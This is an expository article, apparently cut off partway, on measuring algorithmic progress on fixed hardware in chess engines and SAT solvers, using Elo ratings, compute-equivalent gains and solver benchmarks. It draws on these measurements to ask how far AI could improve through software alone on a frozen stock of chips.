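# Software progress on fixed hardware in chess, SAT solving and other fields, and what it implies for AI on a frozen stock of chips

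## How software progress is measured when the hardware is held fixed

Software progress, also called algorithmic progress, is improvement in what programs achieve with a given amount of computation. Hardware progress means faster chips, or more of them. The two usually happen together, because people write new programs for new machines. If a task took an hour in 1995 and takes a second today, the speedup comes from both. A fixed-hardware comparison separates them by running an old program and a new one on the same machine, or giving both the same computing budget, so that any difference in results comes from the software.

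Researchers have made such comparisons for chess programs, for programs that solve logical formulas, for the optimisation software that airlines and factories use in planning, and for a few other fields. The results bear on how much AI could improve through software alone if AI chips stopped growing in number and speed, while research labour became plentiful because AI systems could do the work of researchers.

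Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power stayed at its current level, with export controls on chips in mind. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more or better AI researchers, which then find further improvements, all on a roughly constant stock of computing hardware ("compute"). They concentrate on software because developers can use a better system for research almost at once, whereas factories usually take years to deliver better hardware. They estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, one developer's machines could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

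Assuming a fixed stock of chips is a simplification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the same assumption and points out that compute will probably keep growing in practice, so a model with a fixed stock is conservative in this respect.

Software progress on fixed hardware is hard to measure from AI's own history, because compute grew quickly throughout it. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of software progress from this period may include gains that rising compute drove or made possible, which would make software research look more productive than it would be on a fixed stock of chips. Older fields are easier to examine. For example, a chess program from the 1990s still runs, so anyone can play it against a modern one on the same processor. Grace (2013) made an early survey of such fields, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, to see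 what progress might look like once intelligence became an algorithmic problem.

The analogy to AI is loose, as most people who use it admit. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) conceded that chess is not the field most relevant to future AI; he chose it for its long history and consistent yardstick. One commenter replied that this choice introduces a bias, because fields with decades of steady measurements are those that no single breakthrough solved. In answer to a related doubt, Christiano argued that returns to research in several unrelated fields are still some evidence about returns in neural networks. That seems right, as long as "some" is not taken to mean "strong".

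### Chess engines, SAT solvers and optimisers

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and scoring how good the resulting positions look. It picks the move that leads to the best score against good replies. More computation lets the engine search deeper. Better software searches fewer useless lines, examines positions faster or scores them more accurately.

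Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points 0.76 and 400 points 0.91. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, because only the differences matter.

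Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. For example, setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three parts of "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)". A person can try all eight assignments of three variables, but 300 variables have about 10^90, so a solver has to rule out huge blocks of them at a time. Engineers use SAT solvers to check the designs of chips and software, among other things.

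Linear programming (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear constraints. A refinery deciding how much of each fuel to make from limited crude oil, at known prices, faces a linear program. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route, or whether a firm opens a warehouse (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). Rounding a fractional answer may break a constraint or miss the best plan, so a MILP solver typically splits the problem into cases and solves a linear program for each, discarding cases that cannot beat the best plan found so far. Much of the progress in MILP comes from reducing the number of cases the solver has to examine.

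### Time, problems solved, Elo and compute-equivalent gain

The simplest way to measure progress in solvers is to time the old and new versions on the same problems and the same machine. If the old version solves one problem in 1,000 seconds and the new one takes 10, the speed-up is 100. With several problems, there is more than one valid way to summarize the speed-up. If both versions take 10 seconds on a second problem, the total time falls from 1,010 seconds to 20, a speed-up of about 50, but the geometric mean of the two speed-ups, 100 and 1, is 10. If the old version never finishes a problem, there is no ratio to compute, and the tester has to drop the problem or assign an arbitrary penalty.

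Counting the problems that each program solves within a time limit avoids this. An unsolved problem is counted as unsolved, and problems that were previously out of reach are added once a solver can handle them. But the count is a poor measure of speed. A modest speed-up adds many problems if they were just beyond the time limit, while a thousandfold speed-up might add only a handful if the remaining problems are vastly harder.

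Software progress in chess is usually measured in Elo, with engines given equal thinking time on equal hardware. Published rating lists do not always meet this condition. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, July 2021) examines a well-known list on which the top engine had about four seconds per move on a fairly recent desktop processor, while the rating for the 1997 engine Fritz 5.32 came from a 90-megahertz Pentium. The gap between the two ratings therefore reflects differences in both software and hardware.

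Elo gains also don't convert into speed-ups at a fixed rate, because the number of points gained from doubling computation depends on how much is already in use. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that linear gains in performance took exponential growth in computing power in chess, Go and several other fields. In the discussion under Christiano's post, hippke put the gain per doubling at about 300 points for very small budgets, about 70 in the range where engines usually play, and about 30 after some ten doublings. (Another commenter thought 70 was on the high side.) A software gain of 210 points would therefore equal 0.7 doublings (a factor of 1.6) at the bottom of the range, three doublings (a factor of 8) in the middle, and seven doublings (a factor of 128) at the top. Grace notes more generally that progress which slows on one scale accelerates on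 another, so a claim about acceleration means little unless the scale is specified.

The compute-equivalent gain is an attempt at a common currency. It is the factor by which an old program's computation must be multiplied for it to match a newer program. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it for techniques that improve an AI model after its main training, and calculated it in four steps:

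1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the amount C′ that would bring a model without the technique up to the better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved results on that test as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues caution that extra training tends to help in all domains, while many of the techniques they studied help in only one, so a model with a gain of 5 in arithmetic may not be as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute. They had to rely on other people's published results, and many of their figures are only lower bounds.

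### Two matches, two answers

The results of all these measures depend on how much computation the comparison allows, a weakness that better data would not remove. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that software progress is hard to reduce to a single efficiency multiplier because an innovation may save more on large problems than on small ones, and a field may advance on one class of problems but not on another.

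Suppose an old method needs n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one needs 10n.

| Problem size n | Old method, steps | New method, steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The new method is the same in every row. Only the size of the problem changes, and a bigger machine makes the problem in the bottom row worth attempting.

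In his post, Christiano tries to separate this effect from the rest. He divides progress in chess engines into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Public data are already enough to separate hardware gains from software gains. They do not show how much of the software gain comes from adaptation, which appears only or mostly when the program has the large amount of computation it was designed for.

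His experiment uses two chess engines from very different times, each among the best of its day. Each engine has its native hardware, the kind of machine its developers had in mind. He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and the version of the open-source engine Stockfish that won a leading engine tournament about 26 years later. The engines play two matches.

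- The old engine runs on its old machine. How little compute does the new engine need to beat it?
- The new engine runs on its new machine. How much compute does the old engine need to beat it?

In a hypothetical example from Christiano, the new engine could win the match on the old machine with 1% of that machine's compute, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to compete there. The software has then improved by a factor of 100 at the old scale and 10,000 at the new scale. If the factor of 100 stands for improvement that holds at any scale, the remaining factor of 100 is adaptation. Over 26 years, the improvement is a doubling about every four years (19% a year) measured at the old scale and about every two years (42% a year) at the new scale, and both rates are correct for the same pair of programs.

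The compute-equivalent gain is ambiguous in the same way. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, thought of effective compute by imagining 2012 models scaled up until they reached 2018 capabilities. This is Christiano's match on the new machine, and it includes adaptation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. Christiano's two matches are then two points on one curve. The gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of language models of one modern design, trained with ever more compute. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency measured against an older network design, but against a more recent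 one the gain stays at a constant factor of two, with no growth.

On a frozen stock of chips, the figure from the old machine is more relevant, because software would have no bigger machines to adapt to. But it is probably too low. Christiano notes that it understates progress to the extent that people stopped working on small machines, whereas after a freeze everybody would be working on the machines in place. Software would also not yet have fully adapted to the newest chips when the freeze began.

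The matches need controls to be fair. Christiano asked that the new engine be held to the old machine's memory limits, that thinking times be similar, and that a third engine be used to check the head-to-head results. For the small machine, he wanted the modern engine that plays best on it, even if that engine isn't the champion. In the comments, the plan expanded to running both engines on both machines. In the same month, hippke published tests of an old engine with modern computing power and, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tests of newer engines with the computing power of earlier years.

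### The compute that makes a program

Christiano also wanted to control for knowledge produced by large computers, which may be the most important control for AI. A modern chess engine includes tables of solved endgames, openings tested over many games, and evaluation rules learned from millions of positions. Running it on a 1995 machine limits the computation it uses per move to 1995 levels, but much more computation went into producing that knowledge. He wanted to exclude such knowledge where it took more compute to produce than the old engine's makers could have afforded, or at least to measure its influence. Otherwise, gains from computation would be mistaken for gains from human ingenuity.

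Running compute is what a finished program uses to play a game, solve a formula or answer a question. Development compute is what people use to test, tune and train the program beforehand. The two can move in opposite directions. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied typically took less than 1% of the original training compute to apply, while the compute needed to run the improved model ranged from unchanged to around a hundred times higher or more. An engine with a learned evaluation, by contrast, takes a lot of compute to develop and little to run for each move.

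Development compute is harder to observe. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated it for 36 innovations in language-model training from the experiments in the original papers. He treated total operations and hardware capacity separately, because a method for spreading training over many chips may take very few operations to test but need many chips. His totals leave out failed and preliminary experiments, so they are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though researchers with less compute might still have made the same innovations.

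A fixed-hardware comparison holds constant the compute used to run the software, but the compute used to develop it can still grow. A frozen stock of chips would limit both, and the AI systems doing the research would share those chips with their experiments. A large software gain on an old machine is therefore not by itself evidence that labour alone could have produced it.

### The kinds of evidence

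The cleanest measurements, though still imperfect, come from people who ran old and new programs themselves, as they have for chess engines and SAT solvers. For LP and MILP, much of the evidence comes from comparisons of successive solver versions on a common set of problems, often made by the companies that sell the solvers. Grace would give more weight to planned competitions than to retrospective accounts, and more to problems singled out early than to problems that became famous for their progress. Surveys of many algorithms reduce that selection bias because they include fields where little progress occurred. Data on researchers, code changes and test machines show the effort and development compute behind each gain. Evidence from AI includes measurements of how much less computation it takes to train a network to a given standard, and experiments in which AI agents improve software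 on fixed machines. Only mathematical models deal with a frozen stock of chips directly, and they take their key parameters from the other evidence.

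## Chess engines: old and new programs at equal computing power

The longest-running list of chess engines' ratings reflects gains in both hardware and software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates engines by playing them against one another at tournament speed. Its list began in 1984 with Novag Super Constellation, which had 1,631 points on a 4-megahertz processor. By July 2020 the top rating was 3,558, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The rise averaged about 53 points a year, close to the roughly 50 a year in Grace's 2013 survey.

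The association's testers changed their machines from time to time, and in 2008 this distorted the record. The top rating rose that year by about as much as it normally did in four years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to a strong new engine, Rybka 3, and partly to faster computers that the testers introduced at the same time. Other lists, whose hardware did not change, also recorded a large jump for Rybka 3, but it was roughly 120 points smaller.

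Statistics alone can't easily separate the effects of better software and more compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with their computing power. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings, which left 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But software and compute improved together over those six decades, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of software's effect to compute. The 12% is therefore probably too low an estimate of software's share.

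### A modern engine at the speed of old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke directly varied the computing power available to a chess engine. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough. He wanted to find the slowest machine on which a modern program could play as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a 1997 match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips.

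The modern program was Stockfish 8, released in 2016. To imitate older, slower processors, hippke limited the number of positions the engine could search in a game. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of the same engine and against older engines, which he used to calibrate the ratings. He then converted search speeds to millions of instructions per second (MIPS) using old benchmarks, and MIPS to calendar years.

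Stockfish 8's rating fell to about 2,850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS (million instructions per second). A 100-megahertz 486 desktop processor, introduced in 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. By this measure, a desktop computer with modern software could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. By hippke's estimate, the advantage of modern software is equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

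His 2021 rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used the engine's measured speed instead of MIPS. He started from the rating of 3,302 given to Stockfish 8 by CCRL, a group of testers who publish several rating lists. On the processor behind that rating, the engine searched about 777,000 positions a second, or 17.5 million per move at 22.5 seconds per move. He then played the engine against a copy with half the time, that copy against one with half its time, and so on for twelve halvings.

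| Positions per move (thousands) | Elo | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3302 | |
| 8,738 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8.5 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4.3 | 1903 | 335 |

The first six halvings cost 272 points and the last six cost 1,127. The individual steps are noisy. A match of 100 games, which is what he played near the top, leaves an uncertainty of 20 points or more, so the 14 is a rough figure. (He raised the number of games to 1,000 for the lower half.)

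To date these rows, hippke looked up Stockfish 8's speed on processors that cost under $1,000 when new. It searched about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989, 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995, 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999 and 71 million on a processor from 2021. The date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines of the time reached it around 2006, so the gap is about ten years.

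The new date is also uncertain, partly because it depends heavily on the assumed thinking time. Interpolating in the table gives about 83,000 positions per move for 2,850 points. At 22.5 seconds per move, that is 3,700 positions a second, which the 1995 Pentium exceeds. At three minutes per move, the traditional tournament pace, even the 386 would be fast enough. hippke also allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000, and suspects that adapting Stockfish to old processors could make it a few times faster. A software advantage of roughly a decade seems reasonable, but 1994 and 1997 are both rough estimates.

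In the first experiment, hippke left memory at modern sizes. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already searched, and old machines had little room for one. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, includes a test of smaller tables with version 15.1. In games of about a minute per side, shrinking the table from 64 megabytes to 8 lowered the engine's rating by about 11 points, and shrinking it to 1 megabyte lowered it by 48. The loss grows as the table fills up, and a slow processor fills it slowly, so the loss on a real 1990s machine should be smaller. Memory therefore doesn't seem to affect hippke's result much.

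### Why the curve bends

The number of positions grows roughly exponentially with search depth, so each halving of compute reduces the depth by a similar amount. That loss matters more when the search is shallow. An engine that searches eight half-moves ahead misses many tactics that it would find at nine, but at 20 half-moves, one more seldom changes the chosen move.

*Experiments*, a set of short articles on computer chess, reports how much Stockfish 9 gained from deeper search and more thinking time. Searching nine half-moves instead of eight added 254 rating points, 16 instead of 15 added 83, and 21 instead of 20 added 29. Doubling the thinking time added 109 points when the slower side had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 when it had 20 minutes. The share of draws rose from 55% to 67%, which reduces the measured gain further because draws pull the score towards one half.

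Part of the steep drop at the bottom may be specific to Stockfish. The engine skips most moves at first and returns to some of them as the search deepens, which saves a lot of work in a long search but causes blunders in a very short one. In *Experiments*, the older-style engine ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched four half-moves deep, 44% at ten and 30% at twelve. Stockfish reaches a given depth by searching fewer positions, so comparing the engines at equal depth exaggerates its weakness. Still, the result fits hippke's remark that developers mostly test in fast games with a few million positions per move, and that nobody tunes the engine for much less.

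He also compared his curve with one for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013. Houdini's gain per doubling fell below 70 points only above four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish 8. Every engine tested shows diminishing returns, but they begin at different numbers of positions per move. An engine built for slow machines would probably do better on them than Stockfish 8, so hippke's curve probably understates what modern methods could achieve on slow machines.

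### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Testing an old engine on modern hardware was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Rebel 6.0, a strong 1990s engine, against a current Stockfish overnight. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure the gap between them, because an engine that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000.

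He therefore chose two versions of the same engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor ran Stockfish at about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware had improved about eightfold. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well (uncertainty range 30 to 35). With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 closed 189 points of the gap. He tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

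CCRL's testers, who play many different engines against each other, measured a total gap of 379 points between the two versions, while the Stockfish team measured 631 in its own tests. The 189 points are 50% of the first figure and 30% of the second, so hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms explain the rest.

That division is valid only if the gap includes the gain from faster hardware between 2013 and 2021, and it probably doesn't. CCRL's testers adjust thinking times to one reference processor. The conditions for one of their lists, printed in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025), specify the equivalent of 40 moves in two minutes on an Intel i7-4770K. If the 379 points were likewise measured at equal hardware, they all come from software, and the hardware gain must be added to them. Going from Stockfish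 3 on a 2013 machine to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine then yields 379 + 189 = 568 points, of which compute contributes 33%. With the team's figure for the gap, the total is 820 points and compute's share is 23%.

Counting doublings instead of Elo gives a similar result. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so hardware's share is three eighths of the total. "About a third" is a fair summary for these eight years.

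The 379-point gap also fits the match results better than the 631-point one. If three doublings closed 189 points, or 63 each, and five closed the whole gap, then the last two closed 95 points each on the smaller figure and 221 each on the larger. Returns normally diminish, so even 95 is higher than expected, and 221 is hard to believe.

*The future of computer chess* (Czub, syzygy and Kaan, 2025), a forum dispute, contains a more extreme comparison. One participant reported that a Stockfish development version from April 2020 easily beat Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, on the same machine, although Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time. If so, software improved more than a thousandfold in 15 years. Stockfish added its neural network only after April 2020, so the network cannot explain the improvement. Another participant objected that much of the improvement was possible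 only because of larger memories and faster machines. The reply was that the 2020 Stockfish would run well on a 2005 computer, and that hardware had helped mainly by letting developers play huge numbers of fast test games. A forum post is weaker evidence than a published set of games, but a thousandfold improvement in 15 years is about 59% a year, close to the 54% a year implied by hippke's figure of 32-fold in eight years.

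### Ten years of releases on one processor

The Computer Chess Index (2026) has ratings for Stockfish 8 to 18 on one type of processor, an Intel i5-7500T, at three time controls. Each side gets 8, 60 or 144 seconds for the game, plus a small increment per move. These ratings are close to an ideal record of software progress on fixed hardware.

| Versions | Dates | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
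|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | Nov 2016 – Jan 2020 | +126 | +104 | +131 |
| 11 to 12 | Jan – Sep 2020 | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 16 | Sep 2020 – Jun 2023 | +189 | +119 | +91 |
| 16 to 18 | Jun 2023 – Jan 2026 | +38 | +20 | +44 |
| Total | | +521 | +348 | +356 |

The total gain is 56 points a year in the fastest games and about 38 in the two slower settings. So software alone has recently added nearly as many points a year as software and hardware together did on the Swedish list, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. The pace was uneven, with the engine gaining 30 to 40 points a year before version 12 and 8 to 17 since version 16.

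The project's announcements give a more favorable picture of recent years. Its developers claimed gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over version 16, up to 46 for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19, released in 2026, over version 18. Pohl (2026), an independent tester, plays each version against the latest release in 3,000 games at 30 minutes a side, all on one processor type.

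| Step | Project's claim | Index, 8 s | Index, 60 s | Index, 144 s | Pohl, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 35 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| 18 to 19 | up to 44 | – | – | – | 30 |

The phrase "up to" explains some of the difference, since it lets the project quote its most favourable test. Self-play explains more, because a new version shares most of its code and playing style with its predecessor. A small improvement in search therefore wins games repeatedly, whereas an unrelated engine makes different errors and exploits different ones. The two figures for the gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, 631 and 379 points, suggest that self-play can inflate a gain by two thirds. Pohl's figures come from matches between Stockfish versions, so they may also be too high.

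Draws, by contrast, shrink the measured rating gap. In an example from Stockfish's FAQ, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is plainly the better engine, but its score is 58.5%, a lead of only 60 rating points. Top engines now draw almost every game against each other from balanced openings at longer time controls. Testers therefore often start from positions in which one side has a clear advantage, and have each engine play both sides.

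The choice of openings strongly affects the measured gap between versions. In one-minute games in *Useful data*, version 17 leads version 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings and by 72 from a more balanced set. With the more balanced set, 62% of the pairs of games ended level, compared with 15% for the unbalanced one. The index uses ordinary openings and Pohl uses unbalanced ones, which probably explains why Pohl finds larger gains at much longer thinking times.

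Some of the apparent slowdown since version 16 must therefore come from the scale. A better test is how much extra time the old version needs to match the new one. According to *Useful data*, version 14 needs about 6 times as much time as version 17 in games of 10 seconds and about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds. (The 16 is an extrapolation, since the published games gave version 14 at most 8 times as much time, and version 17 was still ahead.) As the games got longer, version 17's lead more than doubled when measured in compute, even though it shrank from 108 Elo points to 72 with the balanced openings. The two measures diverge because extra time helps version 14 so little in the longer games that it needs a lot of it to make up even a small deficit.

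| Comparison | Years | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish of April 2020 | 15 | over 1,000 | over 59% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 8 | about 32 | 54% |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 10-second games | 3.2 | about 6 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 and 17, 60-second games | 3.2 | about 16 | 139% |

These numbers show no sign of a slowdown up to 2024. The gain is larger where the engines have more compute, which is the dependence on scale that Christiano worried about. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between 6 and 16 is adaptation in his sense, because the old version's flattening curve would produce a similar pattern.

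### The neural evaluation in Stockfish 12

The largest step in the index, between versions 11 and 12, came from a new way of scoring positions. Until 2020 Stockfish used a "classical" evaluation, a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned through test games. Version 12 introduced an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design first developed for shogi (Japanese chess). The search stayed much the same, but the engine now uses this small network to score the position at the end of each line. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, such as which piece stands on which square.

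"Efficiently updatable" refers to a shortcut in the network's first layer, which adds up one list of weights for every input that is present. When a piece moves, most inputs stay the same, so the engine updates the old sum instead of adding everything up again. It subtracts the weights for the piece on its old square and adds those for the new one. A capture requires one more subtraction. In a test reported in *Useful data*, Stockfish's speed fell from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million with the shortcut switched off, and the engine lost about 68 points.

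Even with the shortcut, using the network instead of the old formula cuts the search speed by about half, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In the first large test, described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the engine with the network still beat the classical version by 93 points over 60,000 fast games. Halving the speed lowers an engine's rating by somewhere around 100 points in games that fast, so at an equal number of positions the network's scores added perhaps 200 points. When version 12 was released, Stockfish's developers expected it to win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

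The jump was so large because the network replaced the whole evaluation at once. The classical formula contained only terms that people had thought of and tuned one at a time, and they had already been tuning it for years. The network learned all its weights together from millions of positions that the engine had evaluated by searching to moderate depth. In effect, it instantly estimates what a deeper search would find. That would explain why the gain in the index is largest in the fastest games, at 168 points, and falls to 90 at the slowest setting, where the engine can do more of the searching itself. The network could also be improved further. The classical evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time the developers removed it in August 2023, according to documentation that *SF wiki exploration* quotes.

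The network seems to contain knowledge that engines used to get from elsewhere. Tables of solved endgames with up to six pieces added about 16 points to versions 8 to 11, but 7 to version 12 and less than 3 to version 15. The computing power used in these matches does not include what was used to train the network during development.

Leela Chess Zero, another engine that uses a neural network, was also in hippke's 2020 experiment. It did worse than Stockfish 8 on slow machines: he estimated that Leela would reach about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 would need half that compute for the same rating. Leela's much larger network judges each position better but takes so long that a slow processor gets through very few of them, and on some old machines the network might not fit into memory at all. Leela runs best on a graphics processor (GPU), which evaluates many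 positions in parallel, and its developers chose a search method that supplies positions in batches. Stockfish's network takes less than a millionth of a second per position on an ordinary processor, and its search needs each score before choosing the next position, so a GPU would not help it. In the discussion of Christiano's post, hippke observed that Leela gained slightly more than classical engines from additional compute and lost more when compute was short. He concluded that if future AI software similarly needs a special type of chip, better software will do little for the older machines already in place.

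## SAT solvers: new programs on old machines, old programs on new ones

SAT has better records than most fields because its researchers have held competitions on common machines nearly every year since 2002. Most results are counts of the instances (individual formulas) solved within a time limit.

An instance is a list of clauses such as "(A or not B or C)", and at least one alternative in each clause must hold. The solver returns either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".

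### From backtracking to learning

The standard method of the early 1990s was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised it around 1960. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value and works out the consequences. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. This step, called unit propagation, often forces the values of more variables in turn. If all the alternatives in a clause are false, the solver has reached a conflict, so it returns to its most recent guess and tries the other value.

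DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not A or not C or D) and (not A or not C or not D). If A and C are both true, the first clause forces D to be true and the second forces it to be false. A DPLL solver that sets A to true, guesses twenty unrelated variables and then sets C to true runs into this conflict. It may reach the same conflict again for every combination of values of those twenty variables, about a million in all.

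Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which the solver Grasp introduced in 1996, removes this repetition. After a conflict, the solver traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination, in this case (not A or not C). It then jumps straight back to its guess about A, and unit propagation sets C to false.

Chaff (2001) made the method fast enough for large formulas. Its "watched literals" scheme tracks only two alternatives per clause. As long as neither of them is false, the clause can't force anything, so the solver doesn't need to look at it, and it has nothing to update when it backtracks. Chaff also preferred to guess variables that had appeared in recent conflicts. As Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, recount, CDCL solved problems from bounded model checking up to 100 times faster than any other approach. (Bounded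 model checking asks whether a system can go wrong within a fixed number of steps.)

Later solvers added several refinements. Restarts drop all the solver's guesses from time to time but keep the learned clauses, which gets the solver out of unlucky parts of the search. Clause deletion discards learned clauses that seem unlikely to be useful, since they would otherwise fill the memory. Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search. For example, if x occurs only in (x or A) and (not x or B), the solver can eliminate x by replacing both clauses with (A or B). Inprocessing, which began with PrecoSAT in 2009, repeats such simplifications during the search.

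### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) matched a team of three new solvers on an old machine against three old solvers on a new one. The idea came from a thought experiment about integer programming, and Christiano later proposed the same kind of match for chess. The old machine was a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999. The new one, bought in 2019, had 3-gigahertz Xeon processors with much larger caches. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per instance, so the new machine's larger memory gave it no advantage.

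The instances had to be challenging but still feasible for old solvers and old hardware. The researchers rejected a set from 1992–93 because the modern solver Glucose finished almost every instance in under a second. Another large collection was also mostly easy, and many recent competition instances were too big for the Pentium. They chose 200 instances that others had drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012, sampling so that difficulty followed a bell curve. The old solvers were also selected, with several other programs from around 2000 and earlier excluded because none of them solved even 20 instances on modern hardware.

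| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

On the Pentium, Glucose solved more instances than any old solver did on a machine twenty years newer. When each new solver on the old machine is compared with each old solver on the new one, the new solver wins in eight of the nine pairings. But each group solved 124 instances in total, counting those that at least one of its solvers solved. The researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. In a 2023 article, Fichte and colleagues made the stronger claim that algorithmic progress "dominates", which the equal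 totals don't support.

The best solver in each combination gives a two-by-two comparison.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

New software alone adds 33 solved instances, and new hardware alone adds 20. Together they add 122, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Twenty years of software progress therefore added 33 solved instances on the old machine and 102 on the new one.

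Adaptation to bigger machines would produce this pattern, and MapleSat19 shows the clearest sign of it. It won the 2019 competition and came first on the 2019 machine, but on the Pentium it solved 29 fewer instances than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

Counting solved instances can produce the same pattern without any adaptation. Suppose new software and new hardware each make a solver ten times faster on every instance. If most of the unsolved instances need a speed-up of between ten and a hundred, each improvement alone solves few of them, but both together solve most. Whether this happened depends on how difficulty is distributed. If the logarithm of the solving time follows a bell curve, as the sampling of the set would suggest, and each improvement speeds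 up all solvers equally, the separate gains predict that the new solvers would solve about 126 instances on the new machine. Simply adding the gains gives the same number, which is 69 fewer than the actual 195. The count also cannot exceed 200, which if anything hides part of the joint gain. So counting probably doesn't explain the pattern, unless the difficulties are distributed very differently for these solvers.

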